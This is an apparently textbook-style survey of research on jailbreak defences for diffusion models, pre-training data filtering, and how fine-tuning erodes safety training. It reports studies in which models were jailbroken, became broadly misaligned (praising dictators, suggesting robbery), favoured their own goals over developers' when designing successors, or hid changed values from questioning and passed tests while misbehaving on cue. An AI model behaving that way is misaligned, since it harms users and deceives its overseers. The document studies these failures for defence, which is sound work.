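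Diffusion models can mask a token again and refill it, which decoders cannot do, and defences can use this ability without changing the weights. Lee and colleagues check the first block of text with a small classifier. If it looks unsafe, they mask that block and part of the prompt again, and push the model's internal vectors towards refusal while the model refills the masked text. Averaged over three attacks on the JailbreakBench requests, LLaDA's rate of harmful replies fell from 41.4 to 22.7 per cent, but it was still 63.4 per cent for the attack designed for diffusion models. Dream's average rate fell only from 18.5 to 17.3 per cent. Li and colleagues proposed a defence that combines some randomness in the early steps with a similar repair stage. In their own tests on four models, it cut the average rate from 47.9 to 14.7 per cent, but when Lee and colleagues tried it on Dream, it raised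 the rate to 42.2 per cent.

Retraining with A2D looks much more effective than either, but none of these studies compared all three under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 8.6 per cent for a diffusion-specific attack on LLaDA, measured on the StrongREJECT benchmark. For the same attack and benchmark, Jeung and colleagues report 82.1 per cent and Lee and colleagues 89.0 per cent. The first and third studies used different automated judges, and Jeung and colleagues allowed longer replies, so only changes within one study are very informative.

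The results also come from LLaDA and Dream, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that keep every token they fill in. DiffusionGemma can revise any token in its current block, so it can replace an early word of agreement. These experiments cannot show whether that makes its refusals more robust or whether the model would revise away a refusal just as easily.

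## Filtering and shaping the pre-training text

Developers can change what a model learns by removing, marking or adding text before or during pre-training, whereas refusal training and guardrails deal with what it has already learned. When T5's developers built C4, they threw away most of the web text they had collected, mainly to get clean English and partly to exclude offensive pages. Later researchers have used similar methods to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or to influence its values.

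The earlier models had smaller collections: unpublished books for GPT, the same books plus English Wikipedia for BERT, and web pages for GPT-2.

### Cleaning the web for T5

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive that produces about 20 TB of web text a month. Most of that text is menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. Raffel and colleagues list their cleaning rules in this order:

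1. Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
2. Drop pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words.
3. Drop every page that contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
4. Drop lines that contain the word "Javascript", which are often warnings to switch it on.
5. Drop pages that contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
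6. Drop pages that contain a curly bracket, a common sign of computer code.
7. Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once, keep one copy.

They also dropped any page that a language detector did not classify as English with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

Only the third rule targets offensive content, and it is crude. It removes any page that contains even one listed word. The list includes "sex", so the rule drops a page of advice on safe sex along with the pornography. The list was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

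### What the blocklist removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with every rule except the blocklist and compared the two versions.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably in part because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

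Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the remaining clusters contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

They then tested whether the blocklist affected some groups more than others. For 22 patterns that match identity words, such as "Muslim" or "female", they calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal:

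PMI = log [p(mentioned and removed) / (p(mentioned) × p(removed))]

This is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

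The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, which may be less reliable on web pages. Most of the shortage of African American English was already present in the pages that had passed the other rules. The dialect makes up 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4, and the removal rates imply that it would make up only about 0.11 per cent without the blocklist.

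C4's word blocklist did not remove prejudice. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model made by fine-tuning T5, tended to link Jewish people with positive descriptions and Arab people with negative ones. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" are positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". Dodge and colleagues say this does not prove that the text caused the model's bias. The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary. The English part of that vocabulary came from the cleaned text, so T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

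Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most developers still use basic filters that remove a small amount of harmful content, for example by web address or swearword. Reflection AI filtered sexual content and personal data out of the text for its Beam model and deferred detectors for individual kinds of harm until future models.

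### Marking text by human preference

A developer can also keep offensive text but label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every sentence of the training text automatically and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model then learned by ordinary next-token prediction to continue the marked text:

maximise log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

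where xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its marker. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" marker.

Ordinary training teaches a model to produce insults about as often as they appear in its data. If the markers are accurate, the model can instead learn to give insults a probability near 0 after "good" and a much higher one after "bad". It still learns from the insults, but associates them with "bad", which the developer never uses when generating text.

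Korbak and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. They used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to score the toxicity of the models' output, which averaged 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with markers. They also used this scorer to label the training text, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the scorer's quirks. They also tried to reduce leaks of personal data and violations of a style guide for Python code.

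Training with the markers did little harm to the model's language ability. The model predicted the last words of passages slightly better than one with ordinary training and nearly matched it on GLUE after fine-tuning, but it was worse at writing working code. Removing the badly scored documents also made output much safer, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a sign of lost capability. Training the model to give low probabilities to the tokens in bad sentences was the best defence against prompts designed to draw out toxic text, but it badly damaged the model's ability to predict the last words of passages.

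Using the markers from the start of training worked better than adding them later. On personal data, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. But the protection was far from complete. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write increasingly effective hostile prompts for ten rounds, and the models' scores were still getting worse at the end.

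These models were tiny even for 2023, but Google also used the method on a large model, PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues note that marking only a fraction of PaLM 2's pre-training text worked well against toxicity.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Toxic language is common and takes no expertise to produce, but detailed knowledge of how to modify a virus comes from a small number of specialised documents. Removing those documents might leave a model unable to help someone modify one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons.

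The full filter has two stages. The first passes any text with fewer than two terms from a list of technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. A classifier based on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, then classifies the rest, and so helps shape what the decoder learns. Because over 90 per cent of documents pass the first stage, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

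The researchers trained decoders with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They replaced the text they removed, so every model had the same amount. One version used only the word list, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of pre-training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. Another added the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0 per cent.

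The standard test, WMDP-Bio, made it difficult to measure what the models didn't know. Each question has four answers, and always choosing the longest gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles the internal vectors that harmful text produces.

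The researchers found that filtering caused no loss in common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology. The filtered models also gained little of the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on related text. But the researchers deliberately kept the models weak, training the unfiltered one only until it answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The experiment therefore does not show how much a much larger model could work out from the biology that remains in the training text.

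Teaching the models false biology worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert errors into the hazardous documents, then added the altered versions to the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can still supply filtered-out information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of methods held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

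O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for their test, whose questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, but less so for someone who has the papers and cannot follow them. The test does not measure how well a model trained on filtered text could explain the papers to that person.

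A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by connecting the filtered model to a restricted database for approved biologists only. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests keeping two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Neither arrangement works for a model with downloadable weights, because its developer cannot control what people add to the prompt.

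### Text about how AI systems behave

Pre-training text contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on deception. A model trained to predict this text may also learn how an "AI assistant" is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing only the text about AI.

They also used decoders with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model they removed documents that discuss AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the total. For two others they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The systems behave well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

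The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two options. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

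| Pre-training text | Scenarios in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The second column makes it unlikely that the model had just memorised answers, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions and they share a format. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the other scenarios. When both models had the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unchanged model.

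Tice and colleagues describe the loss of capability as minimal. The average score over seven tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when they added the good examples throughout training, but scores on two of the tests, covering science questions and physical common sense, each fell by 11 points. Adding the examples only near the end gave an average of 47 per cent. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The behaviour test is also limited, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

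In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added commentary to existing documents instead of writing new ones. They selected all the documents that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10 per cent of the collection. Another model then inserted a first-person comment into each document, assessing the preceding text against a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text. The same marker introduces each comment and, later, the assistant's replies, so fine-tuning can connect the assistant to the voice of the comments.

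The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Models trained with comments were better at resisting attempts to get harmful replies than an ordinary model or one that learned nothing from the harmful documents. General ability stayed about the same, apart from a small drop in the versions that got comments in the final stage. But the improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples were written in the same voice as the comments.

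### When to add the text

The two studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last 1 per cent of base-model training. After fine-tuning, that model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that had received about ten times as many examples throughout training. Minder and colleagues found that adding comments late was enough to make models resist harmful requests but did not improve their choices in moral dilemmas. Models trained with comments from the start made risky choices in those dilemmas less often than the late versions, by about 4 percentage points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger one.

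The difference may arise because Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems in the same sort of situation as the test questions, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that their comments had not targeted. Text added late in training may be enough to teach a particular kind of choice, but broader values may take longer. The growth from 4 to 19 points is suggestive, but it comes from only two model sizes, and the larger model also trained on five times as much text.

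A larger study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how strongly text added late in pre-training can shape a model's behavior. The researchers continued pre-training base models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented shipping world. In some documents, AI dispatchers assign jobs by a charter based on fairness. In others, they choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on cases where both approaches give the same answer and tested them on cases where the answers differ.

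After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, the largest model followed it in 90 per cent of test cases. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples favoured the cheapest crew instead, the rate fell to 13 per cent. The model's answers in conversation still supported the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

The charter documents also only partly made up for rules that fine-tuning left out. The largest model followed the missing rules 53 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent without the documents. This matters because developers want such text to cover situations they cannot demonstrate. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. They cite mixed results from the companies themselves. In work by OpenAI, the effects mostly disappeared during training for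 reasoning, while in work by Anthropic, improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

### Whether a model needs examples of harm

One objection to filtering is that a model that has never read abusive text may not recognise a request for it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss some evidence for this from two 2025 projects, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which removed toxic or otherwise harmful text before pre-training. After safety fine-tuning, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text. This is consistent with the earlier finding that filtering makes a base model less toxic, because a model that rarely produces insults on its own can still be poor at spotting a disguised request for one.

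Minder and colleagues also found support for this when they trained a smaller model to predict the comments but not the harmful documents around them. It scored close to an ordinary model on following the constitution, so the comments seem to work partly because the model also learns the harmful text. Tice and colleagues suggest a similar reason why removing text about AI had a modest effect. Their good examples often show a system considering the bad option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about such choices.

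O'Brien and colleagues answer the objection by separating knowledge from tendencies. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts, so a model can do either without having read many examples. But a laboratory procedure is precise, so a model that has never read it cannot easily reconstruct it. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It also warns of filtering's cost, its errors and possible damage to text quality.

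A developer who controls how people use a model can also train a separate guardrail classifier on the harmful documents left out of the model's training data. The model then does not have to detect every danger by itself.

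## How further fine-tuning changes safety training

GPT, BERT, XLNet and T5 made it normal to take a pre-trained model and fine-tune it for a particular purpose. A company might now fine-tune a chat model on its past replies to customers. The model has already been fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, and the company's training changes the same weights, so it can weaken the refusals even if nobody wants that.

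### Why a small update is enough

A few hundred examples can redirect a large model because pre-training has already done most of the work. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how little has to change. Instead of adjusting every weight separately, they trained a short list of numbers z and used a fixed random projection P to spread it over the whole model:

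θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the pre-trained weights. They then looked for the shortest list that reached 90 per cent of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. (If ordinary fine-tuning gave 85 per cent accuracy, the target was 76.5.)

| Model | Numbers needed for paraphrases (MRPC) | Numbers needed for duplicate questions (QQP) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT, larger | 1,037 | 1,200 |
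| RoBERTa, smaller | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 207 | 774 |

The larger RoBERTa has 355 million weights, but training about 200 numbers was enough to adapt it to the paraphrase task. Fewer numbers were needed as pre-training went on. Larger models also tended to need fewer, in a comparison that included XLNet and T5. The study used classification tasks, so the results don't show how small a change would undo a refusal, but they make it less surprising that brief training can do so.

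### Adapters and LoRA

Adapters, the small networks that the T5 experiments added to a frozen model, slow the model down because they run in sequence with its other layers. On one version of GPT-2, they increased the processing time for a single short text by 21 to 30 per cent.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids the delay. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. A Transformer layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W₀, and LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

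h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number such as 4. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour.

An attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 150,994,944 entries, while LoRA with rank r = 4 trains 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at this width. With r = 4 on two kinds of attention matrix, the trained part of GPT-3 took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the whole model.

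After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed, or subtract BA to get the original weights back. LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning. On GLUE, the smaller RoBERTa model averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained weights and 86.4 when all 125 million were trained. Training so few weights can still change a model's behaviour a lot, and several of the experiments that follow weakened a model's safety with LoRA alone.

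### Why earlier training fades

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning covers only the new examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own replies, and a possible update would lower the loss on those replies by 0.2 but raise the loss on refusals by 3. The training program never calculates the second number, so it makes the update. This weakening of earlier training is called catastrophic forgetting, which Howard and Ruder tried to limit in ULMFiT.

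Refusals may be unusually easy to lose during fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons, including that refusals depend on the first few tokens and on a small share of the weights. The aims of fine-tuning and safety training may also conflict. A typical instruction dataset consists of helpful answers, so the model gets thousands of examples of complying and none of declining.

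### Harmless data and weaker refusals

The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the Meta and OpenAI usage policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to score the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5, the most harmful rating.

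| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures differ between rows because each dataset had its own system prompt. Most replies still did not get the worst score, but a developer who had checked only the original model would have missed the change. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Safety also weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

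Most later tests also found that fine-tuning weakens safety training, but they differed on how much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a small Llama and a small Mistral model with five random seeds each. With every dataset, both models became substantially more likely to carry out the 440 unsafe instructions used as a test. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which would have had little refusal training to lose. If the team used those versions, part of the increase may come from a base model learning to follow instructions.

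Their most useful experiment kept the questions and replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these did far less harm, so the content of the answers seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes its weights less.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reported that harmfulness rose substantially after one pass of fine-tuning on Dolly, reaching 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.20 and 0.22 for two Qwen2.5 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate was 25 times the one Fraser and colleagues used with LoRA, which may have made the damage worse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals, though less than fine-tuning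 on harmful data did.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the damage from fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data as comparatively modest in their tests on three small Llama and Qwen models. They also found that a moderation tool flagged examples in some supposedly harmless datasets. They think the risk depends on whether training moves the model from refusing to answering, as well as on whether the text is harmful. This would help explain why studies of "benign" data get such different results.

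People can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards on purpose.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals does harmful things when asked, but fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

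Two controls make it hard to explain the result as ordinary forgetting. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on the same vulnerable code mostly did not when the request said it was for a security course. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the text in the second control is nearly identical to the original training text, and only the implied intent differs.

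The rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of the overall rate, since the eight were chosen for their interesting results. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

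OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it well beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues created correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot when checking a dataset by eye.

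They got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so emergent misalignment cannot just be the loss of refusal training. It also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy.

How common the effect is depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and used 240 prompts to compare each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. Smaller models can also show it. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on bad advice made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned in 40 per cent of its answers, and in which a rank-1 LoRA update to a single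 matrix was enough to produce the effect.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. They think fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more likely because that is an easy way to lower the loss, and the character's other habits come with it. To look for evidence of this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

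Two 2026 studies add support. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). When they strengthened single features in an aligned model, up to 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned. Nadaf extracted a small set of "persona" directions from Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Blocking those directions throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect.

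Nadaf's result is weakened because the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, and a model that learns nothing from the data will not generalise from it either. In Nadaf's training runs on code, the security-course version gave at least as many bad answers as the plain insecure version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent against 1.8 to 5.2), so Betley's control did not replicate in this smaller model.

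Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's internal vectors from before the harmful training to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the average training prompt. After the training, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 pairings of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, so the link is probably weaker for single prompts. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent without changing the content.

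They also tested whether different datasets push a model in the same direction. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse. These results count against a single "evil" direction in every model, but not against personas in general. The OpenAI team had also found that different datasets produced different mixtures of features and bad behaviours, with code differing from the rest. Closeness to the training data may predict where the bad behaviour appears, and the persona features may describe what it looks like. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal vectors before fine-tuning partly predict its alignment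 scores afterwards.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, and that a general loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. That casts some doubt on a hopeful result from OpenAI, where 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 per cent. It does not refute that result, since the models and data were different.

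### Whether models drift back towards pre-training

A more general theory says that models tend to return to their pre-training behaviour whenever someone trains them further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive that a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

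|Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ ≈ the same constant for every dataset i

Here |Dᵢ| is the amount of data in dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is how much further the model's probabilities have moved from that dataset's. If there was 1,000 times as much pre-training text as safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training text. The formula has the same form as Hooke's law for springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further.

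Their first experiment fine-tuned a base model in three steps and saved a copy after each. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's replies gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later copy's replies. Some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two losses in each comparison were also measured on different text, and the earlier copy's replies may simply have been easier to predict.

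The second experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but their behaviour worsened faster in the second stage and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. This pattern is worrying, but the second stage taught bad behaviour directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a model returns to its earlier behaviour when the new data has nothing to do with safety.

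Other evidence fits the theory poorly. Secure and insecure code should disturb a model about equally, yet only insecure code made GPT-4o malicious, so the content of the new data matters as well as its amount. In the shipping experiments of Baines and colleagues, a few contrary fine-tuning examples overrode what the model had learned late in pre-training, which also counts against the theory. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity over a whole training history. There is good evidence that a little data can undo a lot of safety training, but much weaker evidence for a pull towards pre-training in particular. A direct test would be to fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmless text and check whether its probabilities on harmful requests move towards the base model's.

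### Mixing in safety data

The simplest defence is to include some refusals in the new training data. In the invented example above, an update lowered the loss on the company's replies by 0.2 and raised the loss on refusals by 3. If refusals make up 10 per cent of the data, that update raises the average loss by 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 3 = 0.12, so training now works against it.

Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca data when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8 per cent without them to 21.8 with 250 examples and 19.7 with 500, but was 22.1 with 1,000. All three rates were still well above the original model's 5.5 per cent.

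Later work got better results by choosing safety examples carefully. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 150 randomly chosen safety examples lowered a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48, while 150 selected ones lowered it to 1.19. *GR-SAP* (2026) generates synthetic safety data and finds that a 10 per cent share is enough to keep a model's safety training, with half of it, where possible, drawn from cases that are difficult for the model. *DataRx* (2026) found that a small amount of good safety data helped considerably, but a larger share sometimes made models more vulnerable. It also found that noisy data did harm as its share grew.

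### Limiting how far the model moves

A developer can also use a KL penalty, as in training on human preferences, to discourage the model from moving away from its original behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by about 95 per cent. However, the penalty also blocks wanted changes. In one task, the harder levels broke the usual rules, and the penalised model failed to learn those levels. The paper therefore favours mixing carefully selected safety data into the fine-tuning data.

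Stopping early has a similar effect and needs no extra data. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they could stop before it emerged and keep at least 90 per cent of the task performance. For GPT-4o, where they could not save copies, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance. They counted a copy as safe if it had no statistically significant difference from its counterpart trained on secure code, so some difference may remain.

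In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the developer trains the model with a system prompt saying that it is a malicious assistant, then removes the prompt. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad examples, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to 3 per cent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier training stage. With this method, misalignment outside the subject of the later training was 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without it. On average, the method worked about as well as the prompt.

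The suppressed behaviour can still come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a model can pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training, even after any of three treatments: inoculation, diluting bad data with good, or retraining on good data afterwards. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive the behaviour best when their internal vectors are closest to those of the inoculation prompt.

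### Screening customers' data

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect what its customers upload, but in 2023 the standard tools for this were poor. Qi and colleagues ran three of them on 100 openly harmful training examples. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers, and the other two tools flagged between 4 and 27. GPT-4, given a detailed rubric, flagged all 100. Today's guardrail classifiers would probably do better than the older tools.

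Even a perfect filter for harmful text would pass Alpaca and Dolly, and it might well pass insecure code or slightly wrong medical advice. Checking whether answers are correct is harder. The OpenAI team mixed good and bad data in different proportions, which gives some idea of how much correctness matters. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the code was insecure, but for health advice, 25 per cent bad data was enough. A "toxic persona" feature inside the model became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment on the ordinary tests. Monitoring such features could therefore give an earlier warning than reading the model's answers, at least for failures that researchers already know how to look for.

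### Re-testing after every change

Re-testing does not repair a model, but it is the only one of these defences that would show whether the others had worked. A single test is not enough. When Fraser and colleagues changed only the random seed, the share of unsafe instructions that one fine-tuned Llama carried out varied from 73 to 82 per cent. A developer who compared two defences using one run of each could easily pick the worse one.

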